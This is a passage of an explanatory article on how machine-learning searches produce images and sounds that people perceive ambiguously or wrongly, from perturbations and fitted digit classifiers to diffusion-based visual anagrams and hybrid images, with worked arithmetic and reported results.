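The failure of blending shows that the search does more than lay a faint copy of another animal over the photograph. It finds the changes that matter most for the new category, and often reuses what is already there. An artist does the same when turning a drawing of a duck into a rabbit with a few strokes, so the search may still amount to drawing the new animal.

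The viewing times also don't show whether people are being misled or are correctly seeing parts that were added to the picture. The grey squares keep their effect however long people look, but a drawn beak stays visible too. The results do rule out the explanation that fits the 2018 experiment, that people made mistakes mainly because they had too little time. A stricter test than 800 milliseconds would be to let people look for as long as they like, then ask them to name every animal they can find and describe any parts that seem out of place. Somebody who reports a dog with a beak has read the picture correctly, while somebody who sees only an ordinary bird may have been misled.

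Gaziv and colleagues report no such test. They measured how often the search changes people's answers, but the share of those answers that are mistakes could be much lower.

### Changing activity in the visual cortex

The same group has also used robustified networks to change the activity of chosen sites in the brain. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex of three macaque monkeys. This area is the last main stage of the pathway the brain uses to recognize objects. Each recording site picks up the activity of several neighbouring neurons.

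Each experiment took two days. On the first day, a monkey looked at more than 10,000 photographs while the researchers recorded activity at about ten sites. Overnight, they fitted a robustified network to these recordings to predict each site's response to a new picture. They used the network to find small changes to pictures that would raise the predicted activity of one site while keeping the others nearly unchanged. On the second day, the monkey saw the original and altered pictures.

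The perturbations had a strong effect. One site normally fired between 54 and 294 times per second in response to the original photographs. When the search targeted it, its average rate rose to 514, while the other sites typically changed little. The researchers also tested more complicated goals, such as raising several sites together by chosen amounts. For these, the intended change averaged 2.7 standard deviations of a site's normal activity, about two and a half times the size of the unintended changes.

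As with people's answers, the measured changes were smaller than the network predicted. The side effects were larger than predicted. But the network was generally right about which combinations of sites would be easier to change. The perturbations also had to be tailored to each photograph, since the network predicted that no single one would work on all of them.

Robust training seems to matter here too. Reznik and colleagues cite 2026 work in which robustly trained networks gave stronger control over neural activity than ordinary ones.

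These experiments show that the transfer also appears in monkeys' neural activity, not only in the labels people choose from a list. However, a large change in neural activity doesn't necessarily change what an animal sees. The altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals to the researchers, who suggest that many different patterns of activity may go with the same percept. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a dot, so the recordings can't show whether any of the pictures looked like a different object to them.

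## Does it help to train the model on people's own responses?

Most searches for illusions use a general model of vision, such as PredNet, a robustified network or the Bayesian model of coloured erasers. None of these models was trained on people's answers to the odd images that a search produces. The alternative is to show people such images, train a network to predict their answers, and use that network in the search. This training makes the network much better at predicting people's answers. There is less evidence that the resulting images affect people more strongly.

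### Digits that two networks read differently

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, tried this with handwritten digits. They suspected that images on a neural network's border between two categories, such as "3" and "7", might also be on the border for people. To make such images, they trained a diffusion model on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale digit images, and steered it with classifiers.

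At each of the diffusion model's 50 denoising steps, the program also shifts the image slightly to lower a loss. With two classifiers, the loss is essentially

loss = −ln p₁(3) − ln p₂(7)

where p₁(3) is the probability that the first classifier gives to "3", and p₂(7) is the probability that the second gives to "7". If both probabilities are 0.9, the loss is about 0.2. If the second classifier gives "7" a probability of only 0.05, the loss is about 3.1. Lowering the loss therefore pushes the image toward one that the two classifiers confidently read as different digits. In another version, the search uses a single classifier and aims for equal probabilities for the two digits.

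The diffusion model keeps the results looking like handwriting. Without it, the search produced images so noisy that people's answers were nearly random.

The search also used some human judgements from the start. In a preliminary experiment, people said whether each of 20,000 generated images was a digit. Wei and colleagues trained a network to predict the share of people who would say yes, then used it to steer the search and to discard images that scored below 0.5. They also discarded images that missed their target, for instance those where one of the two classifiers was less than 90% confident in its intended digit.

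### What 246 people answered

The researchers recruited 400 people online to identify the remaining digits. Each person saw 500 images and chose from ten buttons, with no time limit. They excluded 154 people who got too many ordinary digits wrong, which left 246 people, 116,715 answers and 19,943 images. They named the collection variMNIST.

For about 80% of the images, at least four in five answers were one of the two intended digits. But people agreed with each other on roughly half of the images, even though the search was meant to produce only images that were ambiguous or that two classifiers labeled differently, so images that are borderline for a network are often clear to people.

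Wei and colleagues counted an image as a success if at least 80% of answers were one of the two intended digits and each of those digits got at least 10%. This standard is lenient because each image had only about six answers. An image would count if five people answered "3" and one answered "7", even though the person who answered "7" could have pressed the wrong button.

The success rate depended heavily on the pair of digits. It was above 35% for 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. The choice of classifier mattered too. When two classifiers disagreed, people chose the digit intended for a given classifier nearly 60% of the time when it was one of the two convolutional networks, about 30% when it was a transformer or a simple multi-layer network, and about 20% when it was logistic regression, the most basic of the five. The simple multi-layer network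 was as accurate on ordinary digits as one of the convolutional networks (both about 98%), so accuracy on ordinary digits doesn't show which model will be a good stand-in for people.

### Fitting networks to a group and to individuals

Wei and colleagues trained the classifiers further in two stages. First, they used all participants' answers, mixed with ordinary digits so that the classifiers could still recognize those. Then they made a copy for each participant and trained it with extra weight on that person's answers. They held back a fifth of the data to test the predictions.

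Group training raised accuracy on the ambiguous digits by about 20 percentage points. These digits have no correct answer, so "accuracy" here means how often the model predicted the answer a person gave. Individual training added about 5 points and improved predictions for 241 of the 246 people. Most of this gain came from images that people disagreed about, where there is more to learn about an individual.

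The fitted networks were also better at predicting which images people would disagree about. The researchers measured disagreement using entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer and rises as the answers spread out. They calculated each network's entropy the same way, using its probabilities. For one convolutional network, the correlation between its entropy and people's rose from 0.08 to 0.74 after group training.

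The original networks were at a disadvantage in this comparison, because the search had picked many of the images to make those networks disagree. When two networks confidently give different answers, at least one of them must differ from any given person's answer. Fitting may therefore bring a gain of less than 20 points on ambiguous digits from another source, such as hurried handwriting.

### Splitting a chosen pair of people

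The final experiment tested whether better predictions lead to more effective images. Wei and colleagues invited 18 people to a laboratory in groups of three and paired everyone within each group, which made 18 pairs. Each person first identified about 500 variMNIST digits, and the researchers fitted a network to that person's answers. For each pair, they then used the two people's networks to find new images that one network classified as, for example, a 3 and the other as a 7. Both people saw about 180 of these images.

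An image split the pair if each person chose a different one of the two intended digits. This happened about 3 percentage points more often with the new images than with the variMNIST images from the first round. The share of images for which at least one person chose a third digit fell by about 4 points.

The researchers also checked whether each person had chosen the digit intended for them. Among the images for which the two people in a pair chose different digits, the share that split them in the intended direction was about 12 points higher than in the first round. The first-round images weren't tailored to these pairs, so about half of those splits should have been in the intended direction by chance. A 12-point rise would bring the share to roughly 62%.

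Even together, the two gains are modest. Suppose 20 of every 100 first-round images split a pair, 10 of them in the intended direction. Of every 100 new images, 23 would split a pair, about 14 of them in the intended direction, so most would still fail.

The 12-point rise is better evidence for personal fitting than the 3-point rise. Two people who both waver between 3 and 7 will often give different answers by chance, without any lasting difference in how they see digits. But chance would not make the intended direction more common than the reverse, so the fitted networks must have learned something about each person. The 3-point rise could come from group fitting alone, because the first-round images came from classifiers that had not learned from anyone's answers about which digit they saw. A third set of images, made with networks fitted to the group or to two other people, could have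 separated the effects of personal and group fitting.

The researchers also tried the earlier steps with realistic pictures of nine kinds of animal. People disagreed about these more readily than about digits, especially for pairs such as frog and turtle. Fitting helped less than it did with digits, adding about 4 points of accuracy for the group and 2 for individuals. The researchers ran the pair experiment only with digits.

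### Steering choices with a fitted model

A study of decision-making compares general and fitted models more directly. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to imitate people playing a simple game. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to manipulate the imitator, and let the adversary play against real people.

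In the game, players repeatedly choose between two squares, and some choices earn a reward. Before each choice, the adversary sets which squares will carry a reward. It is meant to make players prefer one square, the target, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. The researchers fitted the imitator to 484 people's choices and tested the adversary on 157 others. These players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. The adversary had learned to place the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose it, so players rarely saw them.

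Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard mathematical model of learning from rewards, instead of the imitator. When this adversary played against the imitator, the imitator chose the target only 58.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% against the adversary trained on it. So an attack on a general model may lose most of its effect against a model that behaves more like people. But both figures come from simulations with the imitator, which favours the adversary trained on it. The researchers didn't test the Q-learning adversary on people.

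They found smaller or similar effects in two other tasks:

- In a test of self-control, people had to press a key for most shapes but hold back for a rare one. An adversary fitted to 770 people's responses chose when the rare shape appeared. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.
- In an investment game, the adversary decided how much of each investment to pay back. After fitting to 232 people, one version earned significantly more from its 209 human partners than random repayments did. Another version, trained to make earnings equal, reduced the gap between the players.

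*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* describes a later competition in which teams designed reward schedules to bias people's choices. Schedules based on quantitative models of choice did better than those based on general psychological principles.

A search can still go wrong when it relies on a fitted model. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their model to data from ordinary play, but an adversary creates unusual situations that those data don't cover. They suggest testing the adversary on people, adding the new responses to the training data and repeating. Wei and colleagues partly avoided this problem by collecting people's responses to images that a search had already generated. They also propose further rounds, in which they would use each person's network to choose the images that reveal most about that person.

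### How much data does fitting need?

For the digit study, Wei and colleagues collected 200,000 answers for the recognition task and another 200,000 on whether each image was a digit, then discarded a large share of both because of failed attention checks. But adding one more person to a network that already fits the group takes only about 500 answers. Most answers took between half a second and a second and a half, so this probably takes less than 20 minutes.

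These requirements are for tiny pictures with ten possible answers. Wei and colleagues note that one person would struggle to give enough answers to cover more complex tasks, such as judging emotions. Even after fitting, their networks were much worse at predicting people's answers to ambiguous digits than at reading ordinary ones.

A general model can sometimes generate illusions without training on people's responses. For example, pictures altered using robustified networks changed which animal people reported seeing, even though the networks weren't trained on anyone's answers to altered pictures. A search for ambiguous speech also succeeded without human training data.

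### Words that people hear in two ways

In 2018, a recording of the word "laurel" became famous because about half of listeners heard "yanny" instead. Chandra, Kabaghe and Valiant (2021), in *Beyond Laurel/Yanny*, searched for more recordings like it. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it, on synthesized speech. As a recording slows down, these numbers trace a path. The researchers reasoned that a long, winding path might mean the word starts to sound like a different one. They scored each path by dividing its length by the straight-line distance between its ends.

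The researchers drew 200 recordings from the 10,000 most common English words in 16 synthetic voices, favouring high scores. In the first round, 574 people gave 14,370 answers about what they heard at different speeds. After reviewing the answers and listening to the recordings, the researchers judged 11 of the 200 to be convincing examples. They estimate that a random sample would have contained about 4, so favouring high scores nearly tripled the yield. However, they didn't test a random sample. They calculated the 4 from the same 11 recordings, correcting for how they had drawn the sample.

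Some of the shifts were large. At 90% of normal speed, 63% of listeners heard "thrilling" correctly and 34% heard something like "flowing" or "throwing". At 60% of normal speed, the figures were 33% and 58%. For "bologna", 77% heard "morning" at the slowest speed and nobody heard the original word. Listeners who reported a different word were wrong in a way that the digit readers were not, because the speech program had been given a particular word to say.

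### Why ambiguous digits are an easier target

Nobody wrote the digits in variMNIST, so there is no correct answer to whether one of them is a 3 or a 7. They are illusions only in the looser sense that includes ambiguous figures.

Images that divide people are also easier to find than images that make people confidently wrong. Suppose a slider gradually turns a drawing of a 3 into a 7. Everyone sees a 3 at position 0 and a 7 at position 1, so each person must switch somewhere in between. If most people switch between 0.4 and 0.6, a drawing near 0.5 will divide them, and even a rough model can find it. Finding a drawing that divides two particular people requires more precision. If one switches at 0.48 and the other at 0.52, the drawing has to fall between those points, where both may be unsure. This could be why fitting the model to individual people brought such small gains.

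To produce a false percept, the search must hold some fact fixed, such as the equal brightness of two squares, while moving people's answers well away from it. A suitable image may not exist. Chandra and colleagues searched for images that would make their Bayesian model's belief about the scene "confidently incorrect", so an image that only left the model unsure would not have been enough. The digit experiment didn't measure people's confidence, but they took longer to respond to images they disagreed about (a correlation of 0.55). This suggests they were hesitant, whereas some people answered confidently about the erasers.

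Fitting a model to confident mistakes would also require many recorded examples of them. Wei and colleagues could collect disagreements easily because people disagreed about roughly half of their images. In the search for faces that seem to change expression, even the researchers found only about 10% of the results convincing. At that rate, collecting 1,000 convincing examples would mean testing about 10,000 faces on people.

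## How does a diffusion model make one image that shows two things?

Wei and colleagues made their ambiguous digits by steering a diffusion model with classifiers, but a visual anagram needs no classifier. At every step, the program gives a diffusion model the same half-finished picture in two orientations, with the prompt "a duck" for one and "a rabbit" for the other, and averages the two results. The method relies on what the diffusion model has learned from captioned pictures about how ducks and rabbits look, and it doesn't search a model of human vision.

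### How a diffusion model draws

Training starts from ordinary pictures. A program mixes each one with random noise:

noisy picture = a × clean picture + b × noise

The weights satisfy a² + b² = 1, so giving the noise more weight gives the picture less. Each value in the noise is a separate random number from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The network receives the noisy picture and the noise level, and learns to estimate the noise.

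An estimate of the noise also gives a guess at the clean picture, because the formula can be rearranged:

clean guess = (noisy picture − b × estimated noise) / a

To draw something new, the program starts from pure noise. It estimates the noise in the image, uses that estimate to guess the clean image, and mixes the guess with a slightly smaller share of the estimated noise. It then repeats these steps on the result.

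For example, suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.8 and one pixel of the noisy picture has the value 1.1. If the network estimates the noise there as 0.9, the clean guess is (1.1 − 0.72) / 0.6, or about 0.63. If the next step uses weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the pixel's new value is 0.8 × 0.63 + 0.6 × 0.9, or about 1.05. After the last step, only the clean guess is left.

The early steps set the layout of the picture and the later ones fill in colours and details, as Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Diffusion-based Visual Anagram as Multi-task Learning*. When making an anagram, the program can therefore find a layout that suits both subjects before it adds details such as fur or feathers.

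A prompt steers the process through the noise estimate. At each step, the program runs the network once with the prompt and once with an empty text, then exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = E(empty) + γ × (E(prompt) − E(empty))

Here E is the network's estimate and γ is the strength of the guidance. With γ at 1, the result is the estimate for the prompt. If the two estimates for a pixel are 0.50 and 0.52, a γ of 7 turns the difference of 0.02 into 0.14 and gives 0.64. Strong guidance makes pictures match their prompts more closely but vary less.

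### Two prompts, one picture

Geng, Park and Owens (2023), in *Visual Anagrams*, changed only how the program arrives at the noise estimate. Each prompt comes with a view, such as "leave the picture as it is" or "turn it upside down". One step of their method goes as follows:

1. Apply each view to the noisy picture.
2. Estimate the noise in each transformed picture, using that view's prompt.
3. Undo the view on each estimate, so that the estimates line up again.
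4. Average the estimates.
5. Take one ordinary denoising step with the average.

In symbols, the combined estimate is

ε̃ = (1/N) × sum over i of vᵢ⁻¹( E(vᵢ(x), yᵢ) )

where x is the noisy picture, N is the number of views, vᵢ is a view, vᵢ⁻¹ undoes it, and yᵢ is its prompt.

Suppose a picture has two pixels, one above the other. For the upright picture and the prompt "duck", the network estimates noise of 0.8 in the top pixel and −0.2 in the bottom one. For the flipped picture and "rabbit", it estimates 0.4 at the top and 0.6 at the bottom. Flipping this second estimate back gives 0.6 at the top and 0.4 at the bottom. The program then averages the two estimates for each pixel, which gives 0.7 at the top and 0.1 at the bottom, and uses these averages to update the picture.

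Averaging the two estimates once gives only a compromise between the prompts. But the network processes the updated picture in both orientations at the next step, and both estimates reinforce any shape that already fits both prompts. Over many steps (Geng and colleagues used 30 to 100), the picture can develop shapes that work in both views. In one of their three-view pictures, the same spot is a teddy bear's nose, a rabbit's eye and a rock in a waterfall.

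Geng and colleagues used DeepFloyd IF, a diffusion model that draws a 64 by 64 pixel picture and then enlarges it to 256 by 256. They averaged the estimates at both stages. A separate program then enlarged the pictures to 1,024 by 1,024 using only the upright prompt, which did not noticeably harm the other views.

The diffusion model only estimates noise; it doesn't predict what people will see, as a stand-in model does. Its estimates depend on what pictures with a given caption usually look like. People took or drew most of those pictures, so viewers will probably often recognize both subjects, but only experiments on people can show how often.

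Geng and colleagues suggest viewing their method as a way to make adversarial examples against humans. That description doesn't fit well, because a viewer who names either of the image's two subjects is right.

### Which transformations work?

The network was trained only on pictures mixed with noise in a particular way, so a view must turn one such mixture into another. This places two conditions on views.

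The first is that the view has to act on the picture and the noise separately. Linear transformations do this. In a linear transformation, every new pixel is a weighted sum of the old ones, and the weights form a matrix A with one row for each new pixel. Applying it to a noisy picture gives

A(a × picture + b × noise) = a × (A × picture) + b × (A × noise)

which is a transformed picture plus transformed noise, still in the proportions that the network expects. Squaring every pixel value, by contrast, would not work. With weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the square of 0.6p + 0.8n contains the term 0.96pn, which is neither picture nor noise.

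The second condition is that the transformed noise must have the same statistics as the original: a mean of 0, a variance of 1 at every pixel, and no correlation between pixels. A weighted sum of bell-curve noise still follows a bell curve, and its mean is still 0. That leaves the variances and covariances:

Cov(Aε) = E[(Aε)(Aε)ᵀ] = A E[εεᵀ] Aᵀ = AAᵀ

In this formula, E is the average over all possible noise, ε is the noise, and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The original noise has the identity matrix I as its covariance, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the condition is AAᵀ = I. The squared weights in each row must add up to 1, which keeps each pixel's variance at 1. For any two different rows, the products of matching weights must add up to 0, which keeps the pixels uncorrelated. A matrix A that meets both requirements is called orthogonal, and Aᵀ always reverses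 it.

A linear view preserves the noise if and only if it is orthogonal. Geng and colleagues leave open whether a non-linear view could treat the picture and the noise differently and still work.

Any rearrangement of pixels is orthogonal, since each row of its matrix contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros. Flips and quarter turns are rearrangements. So is rotating a disc in the middle of the picture while the rest stays still, as long as the program moves pixels without blending them. Geng and colleagues also made jigsaw puzzles with two solutions. They drew one corner piece, one edge piece and one centre piece and built the whole puzzle from copies of them, so any corner can swap places with any other. Turning a picture into its colour negative doesn't rearrange pixels, but it is also orthogonal because it multiplies every value by −1.

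Tests of the theory used views that no person could follow. One view cut the picture into a grid of 64 by 64 patches and shuffled them at random. Another applied a random orthogonal matrix with 16,384 rows, which mixes every value with every other. The method still produced recognizable subjects, though at lower quality, so the mathematical condition seems to be the one that matters.

### Two views that break the noise

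Suppose a view multiplies every pixel value by 1.2. This view is linear and easy to undo, but it also multiplies the noise by 1.2, which raises the variance from 1 to 1.2², or 1.44. The network was trained on noise with a variance of 1, so it can process the extra noise as part of the picture.

Geng and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to recreate the photograph of the dress. Their view was a white balance, which scales pixel values by a constant, and the results were covered in spots. They suspect that the network treated some of the amplified noise as picture content. Even a successful image would have differed from the original, because the second dress would have appeared only after the colours were rescaled, whereas people see different colours in the original photograph while looking at the same pixels.

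Rotating a picture by 45 degrees causes a different problem. The new pixels fall between the old ones, and software usually fills them in by blending the four nearest. With equal weights of 1/4, the variance of a noise pixel falls from 1 to 4 × (1/4)², or 1/4. Neighboring blended pixels can also share two of their four sources, which gives them a covariance of 2 × (1/4)², or 1/8. That is half their variance, so their correlation is 0.5. The resulting noise is fainter and smoother than the noise the network was trained on. When Geng and colleagues tried such a rotation, the method did not produce a coherent picture.

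Step 4 also averages noise, so the same arithmetic raises a doubt about the method itself. If the two noise estimates were independent, their average would have a variance of only 1/2. Xu and colleagues found that the correlation between the estimates stays close to 1 throughout the process, presumably because both estimate the same noise in the same picture. With a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is (1 + ρ)/2, so a correlation of 0.98 gives a variance of 0.99, which is close enough to 1 for the method to work.

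### Taking turns

Matthew Tancik published code for rotating illusions in February 2023, some months before *Visual Anagrams*. His program alternates between the prompts instead of averaging. It denoises the upright picture as a duck at one step, the turned picture as a rabbit at the next, and so on. Geng and colleagues compared the two approaches within their own method and found that averaging did slightly better. They suspect that alternating pulls the picture back and forth. With four views, each prompt also gets only a quarter of the steps.

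Tancik's use of Stable Diffusion caused a more visible problem. Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which denoises a compressed version of the image and then decodes it into pixels. Each cell of the compressed version describes a small patch of the picture. Rotating the grid of cells by 90 degrees moves the patches but doesn't rotate their contents. A line that should look straight in both orientations therefore comes out as a row of short strokes. DeepFloyd IF avoids this because it works directly on pixels.

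### Optimizing an image with score distillation

Burgert, Li and colleagues took another route in *Diffusion Illusions* (2023). Instead of changing how the generator draws, they start with an image and keep adjusting it until the generator finds little to correct. The technique, called score distillation, works like this for an image with two orientations:

1. Put the image into one of its orientations.
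2. Add a known amount of random noise.
3. Have the diffusion model estimate that noise, given the prompt for this orientation.
4. Subtract the actual noise from the estimate.
5. Adjust the image to reduce the difference, then repeat with new noise.

If the actual noise at a pixel is 0.3 and the model estimates 0.5, the model has counted part of the image as noise. A picture that fitted the prompt would probably be darker there, so the program lowers the pixel's value a little.

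This method is closer to the searches in earlier sections, because it has an objective and improves an image step by step. It is also much more flexible than averaging, because the program adds fresh noise after the transformation and so never passes transformed noise to the network. The program only needs to calculate how a change in the image affects each view.

This makes overlays possible. In a "hidden overlay", four transparent sheets each show an ordinary picture, and a fifth picture appears when someone stacks them in front of a light. In a "rotation overlay", two stacked sheets produce four pictures as one sheet turns in 90-degree steps. The averaging method can't make either kind, because stacking sheets multiplies their brightness values, which is not a linear transformation of a single picture and can't be undone.

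Stacking also darkens the result. If each sheet lets through 80% of the light, four stacked sheets let through 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the program assumes a bright lamp behind them. For the hidden overlay, Burgert and colleagues give the fifth picture three times the weight of the others. After 500 steps of score distillation, they switch to a second procedure. The diffusion model redraws each view to match its prompt better, and the program adjusts the sheets to bring the views closer to the redrawn versions.

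Burgert and colleagues printed the sheets, and the overlays worked, although colour shifts in printing could weaken them. In early attempts, the program adjusted pixels directly and hid the pictures in very fine detail, so the overlays worked only if the sheets lined up to the exact pixel. They solved this by storing each image as a small network that turns a position into a colour, which favours coarser patterns.

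The main drawback of score distillation is that it is slow. Gao and Jia (2026) report in *Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis* that it takes about 1,027 seconds to produce one anagram on a modern graphics card, while Geng and colleagues' method takes 4 seconds.

### What CLIP scores measure

Geng and colleagues compared the three methods without human participants, using CLIP, a network that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. A higher CLIP score means a better match.

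The comparison used two sets of prompt pairs. The first paired the ten categories of a standard image collection with one another, giving 45 pairs such as "a painting of a dog" and "a painting of an airplane". The second had 50 pairs, made by randomly combining styles and subjects from a handpicked list. Each method produced ten pictures per pair, each meant to match one prompt upright and the other when flipped vertically.

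From the CLIP scores they calculated two measures. Alignment is the score of whichever view matches its prompt *less* well, so a picture with one perfect subject and one invisible one does badly. Concealment is the average probability that CLIP assigns to the correct pairings of views and prompts. With two views, a value of 0.5 means that CLIP can't tell which prompt belongs to which view. The conference version of *Visual Anagrams* (2024) gives these averages:

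| Method | Alignment, 45 pairs | Concealment, 45 pairs | Alignment, 50 pairs | Concealment, 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgert and colleagues | 0.225 | 0.501 | 0.233 | 0.501 |
| Tancik | 0.278 | 0.595 | 0.256 | 0.545 |
| Geng and colleagues | 0.287 | 0.624 | 0.275 | 0.574 |

The averaging method did best on every measure, but its concealment of 0.574 is not far above 0.5. The typical picture is much less clear than the best ones. For the 50 pairs, one picture in 20 reached a concealment of at least 0.694.

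We can't tell from these numbers what fraction of the anagrams work. An average of 0.624 could come from a few excellent anagrams among many failures, or from many mediocre ones, and nobody has shown here what score a picture needs before people recognize both subjects.

Readers can't estimate the method's success rate from the showcase pictures, because Geng and colleagues selected them by hand, as they state in the paper. For side-by-side comparisons with the older methods, they chose the best of 100 pictures from each method. They also print random samples, which they consider worse but still high quality. They partly selected the prompts for most of those samples, since some pairs of prompts, such as two subjects in different styles, rarely make a good anagram.

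Prompts seem to matter a great deal. Geng and colleagues report that paintings and drawings work much better than photographs, perhaps because a realistic style leaves less freedom to bend shapes. They also report that human faces work well, but otherwise they found it hard to predict which pairs of prompts would succeed. Burgert and colleagues likewise concluded that the prompts mattered far more than the version of their program.

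Two subjects can be hard to separate because they share features. In one test, the program steered the generator away from the other view's subject, for instance away from "a cat" when drawing a dog. This raised concealment from 0.567 to 0.576 but lowered alignment from 0.255 to 0.240. Cats and dogs both have fur, four legs and a tail, so steering away from one removes features needed to draw the other.

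### When the two subjects don't merge

Apart from views that break the noise, averaging fails in two main ways. Sometimes the generator draws the subjects side by side, such as a rabbit next to an upside-down violin. Geng and colleagues were surprised at how rarely this happened, and suggest the reason is that the generator tends to centre its subject. At other times one subject dominates, so that a cat is obvious in one orientation but a ship is barely visible in the other.

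Xu and colleagues consider both failures serious and made three changes to the method. To stop the subjects from separating, they use the generator's attention maps, which show how strongly each word of a prompt affects each part of the picture. They measure how much the maps for the two subjects overlap:

overlap = sum of the smaller value at each point / sum of both values at each point

The overlap between the two subjects is 0 if they occupy separate areas and 0.5 if their maps are identical. After each denoising step, the program adjusts the picture slightly toward a chosen overlap, and a target of about 0.45 worked best. In one example, the original method drew a small deer's head beside a frog. With the adjustment, the deer's antlers became the frog's legs when the picture was flipped.

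To keep one subject from dominating the image, the program uses a weighted average instead of a plain one. At each step, a version of CLIP trained on noisy pictures scores how well each view matches its prompt, and the program gives more weight to the view with the lower score. Near the end of the process, each view's weight is inversely proportional to the square of its score, so views that score 0.30 and 0.20 get weights of about 31% and 69%. Early on, when the scores are less reliable, the same scores give weights closer to 40% and 60%.

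The third change rescales the combined noise to a variance of 1, which corrects the small loss that averaging causes.

On the 45 pairs, these changes together raised alignment from 0.2583 to 0.2711 and concealment from 0.6744 to 0.6913. With a third view added, alignment rose from 0.2363 to 0.2507. The gains are consistent but small. Xu and colleagues used an ordinary CLIP network for the final scores so that the program wouldn't directly optimize the measure. But the two networks are closely related, so part of the gain may come from quirks they share rather than from clearer subjects.

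Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Geng and colleagues reported an alignment of 0.287 for their own method, while Xu and colleagues measured 0.2583 for the same method on what should be much the same test. That gap is more than twice the improvement Xu and colleagues report. The older methods also rank differently. Tancik's program clearly beat score distillation in the test by Geng and colleagues, but Xu and colleagues found score distillation far ahead of Tancik's program and almost level with averaging. The two groups probably ran the older programs with different settings or versions.

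### Mirrors and lenses

The original method works only with orthogonal views and has trouble with latent models because it transforms noise or compressed pictures. *LookingGlass* (Chang, Sancho and colleagues, 2025) avoids both limits by averaging the clean guesses instead of the noise. At each step, the program decodes the clean guess for each view into ordinary pixels, undoes the views, averages the results, applies the views again and compresses the pictures for the next step. A clean guess contains no noise, so there are no noise statistics for a stretch or blur to spoil.

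This allows rotations by any angle and views through curved mirrors and lenses. One such picture is a painting of a village whose reflection in a cylindrical mirror is an old man's face. Artists have drawn pictures for such mirrors for centuries, but those usually look like meaningless smears without the mirror. A curved mirror stretches some parts of the picture more than others, so simple averaging leaves stripes and loses fine detail. The program therefore splits each picture into layers, from coarse shapes to fine detail, and merges each layer separately.

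*JanusMesh* (2026) takes the idea into three dimensions, with textured objects that show different subjects from different directions.

### Faster anagrams

In June 2026, Gao and Jia addressed speed and resolution by using SDXL-Turbo, a latent model that needs only four denoising steps. Averaging its estimates worked badly, with an alignment of 0.2463. With so few steps, the estimates for a horse and a penguin lead to different overall shapes, and their average fits neither animal.

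The main remedy makes the two views agree on the coarse layout. At each step, the program compares the broadest patterns of light and dark in its clean guesses for the two views. It reduces the difference by adjusting the numbers that represent the *empty* text in the guidance formula, which leaves the two real prompts unchanged. The subjects then have to differ in the finer detail. This remedy alone raised alignment to 0.2703. Two smaller changes, which strengthen each subject where the attention maps show it most clearly, raised the score to 0.2726.

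The compressed picture still decodes slightly differently depending on its orientation. Gao and Jia therefore decode it in both orientations, turn one result back and average the two. This guarantees that the second picture is an exact flip of the first.

Their comparison on the 45 pairs covers most of the methods above:

| Method | Alignment | Seconds per picture | Width in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
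| Burgert and colleagues | 0.2547 | 1,027.3 | 256 |
| Geng and colleagues | 0.2583 | 4.0 | 256 |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.2711 | 16.2 | 256 |
| Chang and colleagues | 0.2574 | 74.8 | 512 |
| Gao and Jia | 0.2726 | 2.6 | 512 |

The new method is about six times as fast as that of Xu and colleagues and produces images twice as wide, but its alignment score is only 0.0015 higher. The alignment scores reported for the methods of Burgert, Geng and Xu and their colleagues match those in the 2024 paper to four decimal places. Since each run starts from random noise, Gao and Jia probably copied these scores instead of running the programs again, which makes the small difference in alignment even harder to interpret.

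More than 40 people also rated the different methods' pictures from 1 to 10, and gave the new method the highest average for harmony, faithfulness to the prompts and clarity. But they had to know what each picture was meant to show to judge its faithfulness, so the ratings don't measure whether they would have recognized the subjects without being told. The method also does poorly with realistic styles and fails on jigsaw rearrangements, which the slower original method can handle.

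### Two pictures that pull on each other

In *Variational Test-time Optimization for Diffusion Synchronization*, published the same month, Lee, Marouf Sofian and colleagues (2026) wanted to replace averaging, which they regard as a rule of thumb, with a method derived from an explicit goal. Their program draws two pictures at once, one for each prompt. At every step, it adds a small correction to the second picture that balances matching a transformed copy of the first against staying close to what the generator would have drawn anyway. The second picture becomes the final anagram, and the program reverses the transformation to get the first view.

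They tested five combinations of prompts and transformations, with 100 pictures for each, and measured picture quality instead of using CLIP scores. Two measures compare the statistics of the generated pictures with those of a reference set, and lower values are better. The new method scored 252.87 on one, against 255.37 for the best competitor, and 175.47 on the other, against 176.14, so the margins were around 1% or less. On a third measure, which rates how good each picture looks, the new method scored 54.40, compared with 52.74 for the best competitor and 41.92 for the method of Xu and colleagues. The new method's corrections take extra computing time.

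The third measure can be misleading for anagrams. When Lee and colleagues let the first picture influence the second too strongly, one of the two subjects disappeared. The rating for visual quality could still go up, because a good picture of a single subject is easier to make than an anagram.

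## How are pictures hidden inside other pictures?

A hybrid image changes from one picture to another when the viewer steps back, whereas a visual anagram has to be turned or rearranged. The hybrid image combines the coarse detail of one picture with the fine detail of another, and the fine detail fades with distance. Diffusion models can now draw hybrid images from text prompts, and a related technique hides words and shapes in generated scenes.

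### Why distance decides what people see

Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, combined two existing pictures. They blurred the first, which left only its broad areas of light and dark. From the second they removed the broad areas, which left its edges and textures. Then they added the results:

hybrid = blur₁(first picture) + [second picture − blur₂(second picture)]

One hybrid image combines a blurred picture of an angry man with the fine detail from one of a stern woman. Viewers see the woman from close up and the man from a few metres away.

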